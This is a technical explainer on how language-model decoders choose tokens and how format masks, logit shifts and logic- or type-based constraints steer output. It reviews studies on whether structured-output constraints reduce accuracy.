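# Steering a language model while it writes: symbolic energy terms compared with format constraints

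## How a language model chooses each token, and where a decoder can intervene

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It scores every possible next token based on the text so far. A separate program, the decoder, uses those scores to choose a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers can change what a model writes by training it further, rewording the prompt or altering the scores before the decoder chooses. Some methods that alter the scores forbid certain tokens, usually to keep the output in a required format such as JSON, a common text format that organizes data into named fields and values. Other methods make tokens more or less likely according to how well the text obeys explicit rules.

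One example illustrates both. A hospital's software queries a model about whether two drugs are safe together and requires a JSON object with a field named "safe". The model has written the field's name and the colon, so the value comes next. According to the facts in the prompt, drug A inhibits the enzyme that clears drug B from the body, and a rule classes every such pair as unsafe, so the correct value is "false". The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "true", 0.3 to "false" and 0.1 to "probably", which is not valid JSON.

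The numbers are invented, but this type of error is familiar in medicine. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026) notes that clinical models can produce recommendations that are plausible but physiologically unsafe. It uses drug-interaction penalties to rank a model's answers for further training, whereas a decoder has to work with the model without changing it.

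### Tokens, logits and softmax

A token is often a whole common word and otherwise a fragment of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which splits into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency", and puts typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI warns developers that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits, so "time" with and without a space before it needs separate treatment. The drug example simplifies this by counting each of its three words as one token and giving the rest of the vocabulary negligible probability.

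The raw score of a token is its logit. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes where it comes from: the network compresses the text so far into a list of some thousands of numbers, every token has a list of the same length, and the logit is the inner product of the two. The result can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With z(v) for the logit of token v,

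p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Logits of 1.79 for "true", 1.10 for "false" and 0 for "probably" have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 10, gives the probabilities of the example.

Other logits would have given the same result. Adding any number c to all of them changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels:

exp(z(v) + c) / Σ exp(z(u) + c) = e^c exp(z(v)) / (e^c Σ exp(z(u))) = p(v).

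A token's probability therefore depends on how its logit differs from the others, and a logit of 1.79 means nothing by itself. "True" is twice as probable as "false" because its logit is higher by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. This also limits steering, because a rule that penalises every possible next token by the same amount has no effect at that step, however large the penalty is.

### Choosing a token

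*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) splits decoding into two steps. The decoder first chooses a probability distribution over the next token, which may differ from the model's own, and then picks a token from it. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the token with the highest logit, so in the example it always writes "true". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "true" six times in ten.

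Temperature, a positive number T, adjusts the distribution between these two. The decoder divides every logit by T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, the three example probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at T = 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the result approaches greedy decoding. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or reduces a probability to exactly zero.

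Sampling from the full distribution causes trouble in long texts. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is practically 1, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. Most deployed decoders therefore remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. Ordinary chat systems thus already remove tokens at every step, based on their probability, not their meaning.

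Greedy decoding involves no chance, but in practice it does not always produce the same output. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42 (2026)*, a study of how models pick numbers, ran identical models and prompts on two machines with different hardware, software and number formats. The greedy results agreed in 93.6% of 125 conditions. When two logits are nearly equal, a rounding difference can swap their order.

### The probability of a whole text

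The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For a text y made of the tokens y1 to yn,

p(y) = p(y1) × p(y2 | y1) × … × p(yn | y1 … yn−1) × p(end | y1 … yn).

The final factor is the probability that the text stops after y, and *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) includes it explicitly. Without it, the formula would give the probability that a text begins with y. The probabilities the unmodified model assigns to all complete texts, given the prompt, form its base distribution.

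Strictly, the formula applies to one sequence of tokens. Several sequences can spell the same string, and *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out that the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. The usual way of splitting the string into tokens tends to account for most of that sum, but the distinction matters whenever a decoder bans a token and the model spells the same word with other tokens.

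Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while a second opening token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first path, with a total probability of 0.30, and misses the second, with 0.36. By contrast, Aboulalaâ shows that sampling each token in turn from the model's own probabilities produces complete texts in exactly the proportions of the base distribution, even though the decoder never looks ahead. The argument applies only when every draw comes from the unaltered softmax. Once a decoder edits the logits, the finished texts are no longer guaranteed to follow the distribution its designer intended.

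### Masks and logit shifts

The natural place for such an edit is between the model and the softmax. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the model outputs a table of logits with a row for each request and a column for each token. Small routines then transform the rows before the softmax, as vLLM's *Logits Processors* documentation explains. The developer of a routine needs access only to the logits, not to the rest of the network.

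A mask removes a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. A logit shift adds a finite number to a token's logit, which changes its odds relative to the other tokens but leaves it possible.

*XGrammar-2* (2026), a system for producing structured output, masks every token that would break a given grammar. The decoder then rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities, samples a token, and recomputes which tokens the grammar allows next. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, describe this loop as the de facto method for constraining language models.

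*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a logit shift. The researchers scored tokens by how unusually common they are in texts at a given reading level. At each step, they added the same constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among the model's most probable candidates. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrote texts this way, a second model judged 84.5% of the results to be at the intended level, compared with 37.1% with prompting alone. Accuracy peaked at a constant of 1.5 and fell with larger ones.

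A very large negative shift has almost the same effect as a mask. OpenAI's interface lets developers set a bias between −100 and 100 for individual tokens, and a bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. OpenAI cautions that the unwanted word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. A true mask would have the same problem, because it also acts on tokens, while developers usually care about words or meanings.

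In the framework of Ji and colleagues, logit shifts and masks are closely related because both modify the same optimisation problem. Sampling at temperature T uses the distribution that maximises the expected logit plus T times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. A logit shift changes the logits in that problem, while a mask leaves the permitted tokens' logits unchanged and allows only distributions over those tokens.

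Under greedy decoding, changing the logits affects the output only if it changes which token has the highest logit. A mask must remove the top token to do this, while a shift must be large enough to move another token above it. When all requests are greedy, vLLM skips any routine that cannot change the top token, such as one that removes unlikely tokens.

### Energy

Rules apply to what a text says, and often only a finished sentence settles whether it obeys them. It helps to have a way of scoring whole texts that combines easily with probabilities. Statistical physics supplies one. An energy E(y) is a number assigned to each text y, and it defines a distribution in which

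p(y) ∝ exp(−E(y)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The actual probability of a text is exp(−E) divided by Z, the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts. There are far too many texts to compute Z, but comparing two texts does not require it. A text whose energy is higher by 2 is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as probable. Adding a constant to every energy does not change the probabilities, for the same reason as with logits. A softmax is this formula applied to single tokens, with the logits as negative energies.

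A language model already fits the energy scheme. The energy of a text under the base distribution is −log p(y), and since p(y) is a product of one probability per token, this energy is a sum of one term per token. Dai and Du (2026) observe in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that if a distribution over texts comes from a global energy, the exact probability of the next token depends on a sum over every way the text could continue. That sum is too large to compute, so an ordinary language model learns to approximate it directly, and its logits are the approximation. A hand-written rule that scores only the text written so far does not account for what may follow.

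Energies are convenient because they add. For two energies E1 and E2,

exp(−(E1(y) + E2(y))) = exp(−E1(y)) × exp(−E2(y)),

so the distribution for the summed energy is proportional to the product of the two separate distributions. A text needs reasonable probability under both to do well. This is different from averaging two distributions, where a text that only one of them favours keeps a fair share. If breaking a rule costs an energy of 2, a text that breaks two such rules has energy 4 and is 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 times as probable as an otherwise equal text that breaks neither. Raising the cost without limit drives the probability of offending texts to zero, which turns the penalty into a hard constraint.

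Dai and Du warn that energies from different sources have no common scale, so whoever adds them must choose weights. The language model's energy is measured in units of log-probability, but a count of broken rules has no natural unit. Somebody has to decide how large a penalty, in logit units, each violation should carry. This number is usually written λ.

### What the format leaves open

In the drug example, a format constraint masks "probably". The remaining probabilities rescale to two thirds for "true" and one third for "false", so their ratio is still two to one. A greedy decoder writes "true" with or without the mask. Both answers are valid JSON, so checking the syntax can't show which is correct.

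Measurements on real models show the same separation. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, each with a schema, a formal description of the fields and types the output must have. Between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs fitted the schema without masking, and all of them did with masking. Masking also improved some content. For example, one model that had written prices as text wrote the correct numbers when it was forced to use numbers. Other errors remained. One task required a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema permitted. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

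Fourteen hand-made tasks are a small sample, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call software tools correctly. For the Llama and Mistral models, which already produced valid calls, imposing the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5.

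Masking improves correctness when the mistake is one of form. In the drug example, however, the model gives a higher probability to a well-formed answer that contradicts the facts in its prompt. Those facts and the rule about enzymes favour "false". To correct the mistake, a decoder would have to use them to choose between two tokens that the format treats alike.

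## Format constraints: masking tokens that would break the syntax

To mask "probably" in the drug example, a decoder needs a second program, called the engine, to work out which tokens are allowed next after each token. A developer supplies the rules as a regular expression, a JSON schema or a grammar. The engine compiles them into a machine that reads text character by character and tracks how the text may continue.

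### From a pattern to a mask

Suppose the hospital's software accepts only two replies, `{"safe": true}` and `{"safe": false}`. A regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, covers both:

`\{"safe": (true|false)\}`

The engine turns this expression into a finite automaton, a set of numbered states joined by arrows, each labeled with one character. The opening brace leads from state 0 to state 1, the quotation mark from state 1 to state 2, and so on. After the colon and the space, the automaton is in state 9. Two arrows leave that state, one for "t" and one for "f".

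The engine now tests each token in the vocabulary by following its characters along the arrows from state 9. The token "true" passes, and so does "t", because the model can still write "rue" afterwards. "Probably" fails at its first letter. The engine masks all the failing tokens, and the decoder picks one of the rest. The engine then moves the automaton along the characters of that token, and the next round starts from the new state. The token that ends the text is available only in a final state. At every step the unfinished text is a completable prefix, meaning that at least one continuation would make it valid.

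A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so an engine can compute the mask for each state beforehand and look it up during generation. No finite automaton can handle JSON in general, because lists can be nested to any depth and a fixed number of states cannot keep count of the open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) converts the grammar into a pushdown automaton, which has one small finite automaton per rule and a stack that records the unfinished rules. The engine adds an entry to the stack when it enters a rule and removes the entry when it completes the rule. If the text so far can be parsed in more than one way, the engine keeps a stack for each parse and allows any token that fits at least one of them.

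An Earley parser does the same job by keeping a set of partly matched rules at each position in the text, rather than working with one stack at a time. For each rule, it records how much has matched and where the match began. *XGrammar-2* switched to this design because the number of states in a pushdown automaton can grow exponentially when a grammar is ambiguous.

### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

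A grammar divides a text into quotation marks, commas, field names and values, but a model's vocabulary divides it differently. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a brace and a comma, while a word inside a string may take three tokens. Some tokens contain only part of a character, since a character outside the basic Latin alphabet can occupy several bytes. XGrammar therefore runs its automaton on bytes.

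Some tokens consist of a quotation mark followed by a closing square bracket. When the model is in the middle of a string, the quotation mark can legally end it, but the bracket is legal only if the string belongs to a list. If the string belongs to an object, the engine has to reject the whole token. The position inside the string doesn't show which case applies, so the engine has to check the stack.

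With the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, Dong and colleagues found that only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed the stack. They then worked out in advance what could follow each rule, which let them reject all but 120 of these tokens early. The engine checks all the other tokens before generation begins and stores the results.

A simpler engine could accept only tokens that end exactly where a grammar symbol ends. It would still produce valid JSON, but it would ban many tokens that the model normally uses, so the model would have to write the same text with an unusual sequence of tokens.

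### The engines in use

vLLM's *Structured Outputs* documentation shows what developers can ask for. They can require one answer from a list, a match with a regular expression, a JSON object that fits a schema, or a text that follows a context-free grammar. They can also set a structural tag, which enforces a schema only between given markers and leaves the rest of the text free. vLLM hands the computation of the masks to an engine and offers XGrammar, llguidance, Outlines and lm-format-enforcer. By default it chooses one to suit the request.

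Outlines uses finite automata and prepares its masks before generation, while llguidance uses an Earley parser. IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description* lists regular expressions, context-free grammars and "a large subset" of JSON schemas among the formats llguidance accepts. A developer whose schema goes beyond that subset needs to check the finished output separately.

XGrammar-2 is designed for agents, which mix free text with calls to software tools. It lets the model write freely until a tag appears, such as one that names a weather service. It then switches to the grammar for that service's arguments and returns to free text when the call is complete. One request may offer hundreds of tools, so the engine compiles most parts of the grammar only when the text reaches them. On two tool-calling formats, compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for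 the original XGrammar.

Each project is fastest in its own speed tests. guidance-ai, which maintains llguidance, reports about 50 microseconds per mask on a benchmark of difficult JSON schemas and says other libraries are 10 to 1,000 times slower. *XGrammar-2* measured an earlier version of llguidance at about 250 microseconds per token on one tool-calling format and over 1,000 on another. Both results may be right, because the inputs were so different. The difference hardly matters for most users, because running the model takes far longer than computing the mask. Generation with XGrammar-2 was at most 6% slower than unconstrained generation.

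### Feasible mass

In the drug example, the mask allows only "true", with probability 0.6, and "false", with probability 0.3. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the sum of the allowed probabilities the feasible mass and write it α. Here α = 0.9, and dividing both probabilities by it gives the two thirds (0.667) and one third (0.333) from before.

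The same division happens at every step. If αt is the feasible mass at step t, the mask changes the probability of each allowed token from p(yt | y1 … yt−1) to p(yt | y1 … yt−1)/αt. Multiplying these over a whole valid text y, including the token that ends it, gives

q(y) = p(y) / (α1 × α2 × … × αn),

where q is the probability under the mask and p the base probability.

Suppose the model opens its reply with a brace half the time and otherwise starts an English sentence. The mask allows only the brace, so the feasible mass at the first step is 0.5. If the model then writes the field name and the final brace with certainty, the base probability of `{"safe": true}` is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and that of `{"safe": false}` is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The product of the feasible masses is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and dividing both probabilities by it gives 0.667 and 0.333 again.

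Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. This total cannot exceed 1, so no valid text loses probability, and all the probability that valid texts gain comes from invalid ones. Two valid texts can still gain by different factors if the feasible masses at their steps differ, which changes the ratio between their probabilities.

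The formula describes random sampling. Under greedy decoding, a mask changes the choice of token only when it removes the top one, so it alters only outputs that would otherwise have broken the format.

Reddy and colleagues also use α, the feasible mass, to calculate how far the mask shifts the model's distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average log-ratio of the masked to the original probabilities. The ratio is 1/α for every allowed token, so the divergence at one step is log(1/α), which is 0.11 when α is 0.9 and 4.6 when α is 0.01. They call the expected total over a text the "projection tax" and argue that it accounts for wrong answers. In one of their examples, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 but may write only a JSON object with the final answer. The feasible mass is close to zero at the first few tokens, and the masked model answers 27, which is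 the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14.

### Do format constraints make models less accurate?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues drew wide attention to whether format constraints harm reasoning with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. According to the summary in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), they found that models reasoned much worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter requirements did more damage. But a developer who wants JSON usually both asks for it in the prompt and masks tokens that would break the syntax, and either could be responsible for the damage.

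Fan's main experiments requested a format in the prompt without masking any tokens. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt demanded a detailed JSON object. With an equally detailed prompt that allowed ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%. Much of the drop came from answers that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. Asking for a format can therefore lower a model's score even without a mask.

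Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking by running the same prompts with and without a mask. Across six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask by 1.6. The mask raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy barely changed. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy from the request. Haiku's result conflicts with Fan's, perhaps because Fan's JSON object was far more elaborate. The accuracy of one of the three, GPT-5.4-nano, did collapse under a mask for XML, where the model filled the answer field with a promise to do the calculation.

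Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested six models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark and counted correct answers in any format. The largest model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described a JSON schema, and 47.6% when a mask also enforced the schema. Across the six models, describing the schema lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

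Draft-conditioned constrained decoding remedies this with two passes. The model first answers in free text, then receives the question and this draft and writes the final JSON under the mask. The mask is unchanged, but having a finished answer in the context makes the required tokens more likely. For the 1B model on MATH500, the feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

In the main comparison, an output counted only if its answer was correct and its format was valid. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 1B model's score rose from 15.2% with ordinary masking to 39.0% with a draft, and the 14B model's score rose from 86.4% to 95.2%. The average over all models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

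Some of this gain comes from generating more text. On MATH500, a 1.5B model improved from 15.0% to 38.2% with a draft of normal length, but only from 14.0% to 17.4% when each method had 600 tokens in total. The second pass also adds little reasoning. In the four models for which Reddy and colleagues report these figures, the final output was correct for 73% to 84% of correct drafts and for at most 3.3% of wrong ones.

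### The case that masking does no harm

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier studies had attributed to the mask effects that came from differences in prompts and expected formats. The company dottxt, which develops Outlines, had made a similar objection to Tam and colleagues in 2024. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected output format the same and switched only the mask on and off. They used eleven open models, ten to solve the tasks and one to extract answers from other models' text.

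They distinguish three kinds of constraint that a mask can enforce. A format constraint fixes the output's structure but lets the answer field hold any string. A validity constraint also limits the answer to values that the task allows, such as a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint controls how the model works towards the answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step". In the drug example, requiring an object with a field named "safe" is a format constraint, and requiring that field to hold "true" or "false" is a validity constraint.

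Most of the improvement came from validity constraints. In one task, Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning in free text before giving its answer as JSON. It scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a format constraint. Adding a validity constraint that required four letters raised the score to 71.0%. This gain of 17.4 percentage points is the paper's largest from validity constraints. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With the mask, it could not close the string after three letters, so it added the missing "a".

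Reasoning constraints were less dependable. The fixed opening usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed validity constraint in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. They translated the official specifications of web services into regular expressions, so that a model writing code for a service could use only addresses, methods and arguments that exist. This eliminated illegal ones, and on 395 synthetic tasks the number of correct calls rose on average by 143% when the code already named the address and by 209% when the model had to find it. A specification contains a good deal of information about which calls can be correct, unlike the rules of JSON, which contain none about the answer to a mathematics problem.

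Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that masking cannot reduce accuracy. The proof assumes a fixed reasoning trace and a single correct answer string, Y*, that satisfies the constraint. The probability of Y* under the mask is its base probability divided by the feasible masses along its path. None of these masses exceeds 1, so the probability of a correct answer never falls, and it rises whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen along that path.

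### How both findings can be true

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on its premises. It does not need a fixed reasoning trace, which seems the most restrictive premise because a mask that covers the whole output also changes the reasoning. Nor does it need a single correct string. The mask does not lower the probability of any complete text, reasoning included, that fits the format and that a grader would mark correct, so the total probability of these texts does not fall either.

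A format mask can lower accuracy if it blocks answers the grader would accept. For example, "The answer is 14" is a correct reply to the equation above, but a JSON mask reduces its probability to zero.

Suppose a model is given a mathematics problem and told to reply with a JSON object that contains only the answer. In 70% of cases it explains its reasoning in prose instead, and 80% of those answers are right. In the other 30% it writes the JSON object immediately, and 30% of those answers are right. A lenient grader, who accepts any format, marks 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of the answers correct. A strict grader, who accepts only valid JSON, marks 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% correct. With a mask, the model always writes the JSON object immediately and both graders mark 30% correct, which is less than half the lenient grader's earlier figure and more than triple the strict grader's.

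The results of Reddy and colleagues on MATH500 follow this pattern closely. They scored prompts that described the schema in both ways:

| Model size | Schema in prompt, any correct answer counts | Schema in prompt, only valid output counts | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
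| 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Accuracy with the mask is far lower than the lenient scores, but the same as or slightly higher than the strict ones. Without the mask, the 14B model gave the right answer to 70.8% of the problems but put it into valid output for only 47.0%. The mask made the format reliable but did not recover the correct answers that had been outside it.

Nguyen and colleagues graded strictly. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when it had to reason inside a JSON object without a mask, and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. Only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs parsed. Across the models, common causes of parsing failure were putting the JSON after a free-form explanation and wrapping it in code-block markers. Most people would call those answers correct. The paper acknowledges that the strict grading may seem harsh, and notes that the proof's main premise would fail if the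 schema excluded outputs the grader accepts.

Grading also helps explain why Lee and colleagues found such a small loss. They too accepted correct answers outside the format, but more than half of their models' outputs already followed it without a mask, so the mask had less free text to remove. Their average also covers four formats and three benchmarks. For JSON on the same 500 problems, the mask's effect ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 10.9, which is closer to the losses Reddy and colleagues measured.

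A few results do not fit this pattern. On GSM8K, the 14B model scored 91.1% with a prompt alone and 86.4% with a mask, even under strict grading. A loss that large would be very unlikely if the prompts were identical and the mask allowed everything the grader accepted. The cause is more probably a difference between the two set-ups, perhaps in the wording of the prompt or the spacing that the mask allowed.

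When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field for GSM8K from a string to an integer, the masked 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.9%, even though all the correct answers are integers. The integer schema allows the bare number 18 but forbids the string "18", with its quotation marks, so a model that tends to write the quoted form has to produce less familiar text.

The two papers interpret a small feasible mass in opposite ways. Reddy and colleagues take it to mean that the mask has pushed the model far from its natural output, while Nguyen and colleagues take it to mean that the mask has removed many invalid continuations and raised the probability of the correct one. The feasible mass does not measure whether the removed texts were any good.

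The strict score matters for the hospital's software, because a program that expects JSON cannot use a paragraph of prose. But the lenient score shows that the model could have done better, and much of the difference can be recovered, most reliably by letting the model reason before the mask applies. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass, which improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. In an extreme case reported by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama3-8B was tested on the last-letter task under the same kinds of constraint. It scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside the JSON object and 71.0% when it reasoned first and only the answer had to be JSON. Structural tags let a model reason freely and then answer in JSON in a single pass.

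The prompt should describe the format even when a mask enforces the schema. vLLM recommends this, and Lee and colleagues left out masking without format instructions because it produced incoherent text.

Reasoning first could also help with the two drugs. A model that has just written that drug A blocks the enzyme that clears drug B may well give "false" the higher probability when it reaches the field. If "true" is still more probable, the mask will allow it, because the regular expression contains no information about enzymes.

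## Hard constraints on meaning: types, logic and world rules

The facts about the two drugs do not fit into a regular expression, but a developer can write them as a logic program, a list of facts and rules from which a solver draws conclusions:

```
inhibits(drug_a, enzyme_1).
clears(enzyme_1, drug_b).
unsafe(X, Y) :- inhibits(X, E), clears(E, Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", so the last line means that X and Y are unsafe together if X inhibits an enzyme E that clears Y. A solver derives from these lines that drugs A and B are unsafe together. An engine that consults the solver can then mask "true" as well as "probably". Only "false" remains, so the decoder writes it even though the model gave it a probability of 0.3.

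Researchers use the term "semantic constraint" both for such a requirement and for requirements about types and variable names, and readers may take it to cover factual accuracy too. What a decoder can do differs greatly among the three.

### Context, stated facts and truth

A text can follow a grammar and still be wrong in its context. Suppose the hospital's model writes a database query for the column "allergy", but the column is named "allergies". The query is grammatical SQL, the standard language for databases, but the database rejects it. An engine that holds the list of columns can mask the wrong name. Programming languages have many similar rules. For example, a program may use only variables that it has declared, and it may not assign a word to a variable that holds numbers.

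The drug answer has to agree with the stated facts, but the engine can check it only against facts that somebody has formalised. If the prompt adds in ordinary prose that the patient stopped taking drug A last year, and nobody translates that sentence into logic, the engine still masks "true".

No decoder can enforce the right answer about whether drug A inhibits the enzyme, because that depends on chemistry. If the developer forgot the first line of the program, and the engine treats every pair it cannot prove unsafe as safe, it would mask the correct answer, "false", and force the model to write "true", however high a probability the model gave "false". A graded penalty would have left "false" possible.

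### From required words to typed programs

NeuroLogic (Lu and colleagues, 2021), an early system, let users require certain words in a sentence, such as "dog", "frisbee" and either "catch" or "caught". It builds on beam search, in which the decoder keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, extends all of them and retains the best. According to *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025), NeuroLogic chooses which texts to retain by their probability and by how far they already satisfy the constraint. It checks only that the words are present and does not test whether the sentence makes sense.

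Researchers next applied hard constraints to database queries. PICARD (Scholak and colleagues, 2021) combined a SQL grammar with additional SQL-specific checks, as Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo note in *SEM-CTRL* (2026). One such check is whether a column belongs to a table that the query uses. Synchromesh (Poesia and colleagues, 2022) generalized the idea with a "completion engine", a program that takes an unfinished query and returns the tokens that may follow. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, point out that Synchromesh verifies the whole program again after every token and handles only fairly simple languages.

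Mündler and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to TypeScript, a widely used language with a rich type system. They built automata in which every reachable state leads to at least one well-typed program. These automata work on characters, so whoever writes them has to deal with spacing, operator precedence and types at once.

### How ChopChop checks an unfinished program

After each token, the engine has to determine whether any continuation of the code would pass the type checker. Running an ordinary type checker on the unfinished code isn't enough, because it can reject code that the model could still complete correctly. Suppose a program needs a number and the model has written `1 + myString`. As a finished expression this is an error, but the model may be about to add `.length`, which gives the number of characters in the string.

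Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, write this question as a formula, in which w is the unfinished text, w′ a continuation and Φ the constraint:

completable(w, Φ) = there is a w′ such that Φ(ww′) is true.

A monitor is a program that predicts whether a partial text can still be extended into a valid one. It is sound if every text it accepts can be extended this way, and complete if it accepts every text that can. An unsound monitor lets the model continue some texts that can no longer become valid, and an incomplete one blocks some that could have.

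ChopChop also checks the finished program and returns it only if it passes, so an unsound monitor may leave it with nothing to return but cannot make it return an invalid program. If the monitor is complete, every valid program that ordinary top-k or top-p sampling could have produced remains at least as probable under the monitor, as with a format mask.

Nagy and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy task in which the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. In their example, the model has written `1+2`, and the two most likely next tokens are `+` and `2`. A plus sign would end the number 2, which is even, so nothing written afterwards could make the sum valid. Another `2` is fine because `1+22` can still become `1+221`, which equals 222.

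ChopChop works this out in four steps:

1. It splits the text into numbers and signs in every way that the next character could still allow. In `1+2`, the 2 may be a complete number or the start of a longer one.
2. For each split, it builds a description of all the programs that the text could become. There are infinitely many, but the description is finite because parts of it refer back to themselves, as the rules of a grammar do.
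3. It runs functions called pruners, which remove programs that break the constraint. One pruner keeps only odd numbers. It deletes the complete number 2 and narrows "2 followed by more digits" to "2 followed by digits, the last of them odd". Another keeps only even totals, which result from adding two even numbers or two odd ones.
4. It checks whether any program is left. If so, the text is completable.

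For `1+2+`, the only possible split treats 2 as a complete number. The first pruner deletes that split, so no program remains and ChopChop rejects the second plus sign.

The user supplies only a grammar and the pruners. Pruners act on a program's structure rather than its characters, so whoever writes them does not have to think about spaces and brackets.

Types are harder to handle than odd numbers. A type pruner uses the declared variables and the type that the context requires to remove programs that do not fit. Function calls are difficult because a function that returns a number could accept any of infinitely many argument types, including numbers, strings and other functions. ChopChop therefore leaves the argument unchecked until the model has finished writing the function's name, then looks up which type the function accepts. This delay loses little because models write from left to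 right and the name comes before the argument. ChopChop also tracks the types of functions that take other functions only to a depth of three. Its type monitor is therefore complete but not sound, and Nagy and colleagues note that no monitor for this problem can be both.

### What the checks achieved for code

Nagy and colleagues tested ChopChop with three code models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, each at five temperatures. One test used 72 small TypeScript tasks, which gave 1,080 runs. Without a constraint, 781 of the programs compiled. With a grammar alone, only 651 compiled, because the grammar covered only part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. Adding the type pruner raised the number to 932.

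Mündler and colleagues' tool reached 1,035 on the same tasks, mainly because it supports more of the language. At high temperatures, the models tended to use features they had been told to avoid, which ChopChop then had to block. All these figures count programs that compile, including any that compute the wrong number.

In another test, the models had to rewrite a formula as an equivalent program in a small invented language. ChopChop enforced equivalence with an e-graph, a data structure that compactly stores all the programs obtainable from the original by rules such as "x + y may become y + x". When the prompts let the models mark off their code from surrounding explanation, 26 out of 150 runs succeeded without a constraint, 39 with a grammar and 124 with the equivalence check. When the output had to be code alone, the totals were 0, 0 and 118.

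A grammar constraint can accept text that doesn't answer the task. Constrained only by the grammar, CodeLlama-7B began its answer with "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". In the invented language, a row of names is a series of function calls, so the English sentence was a grammatical program. The equivalence check rules it out because none of those names occurs in the original formula.

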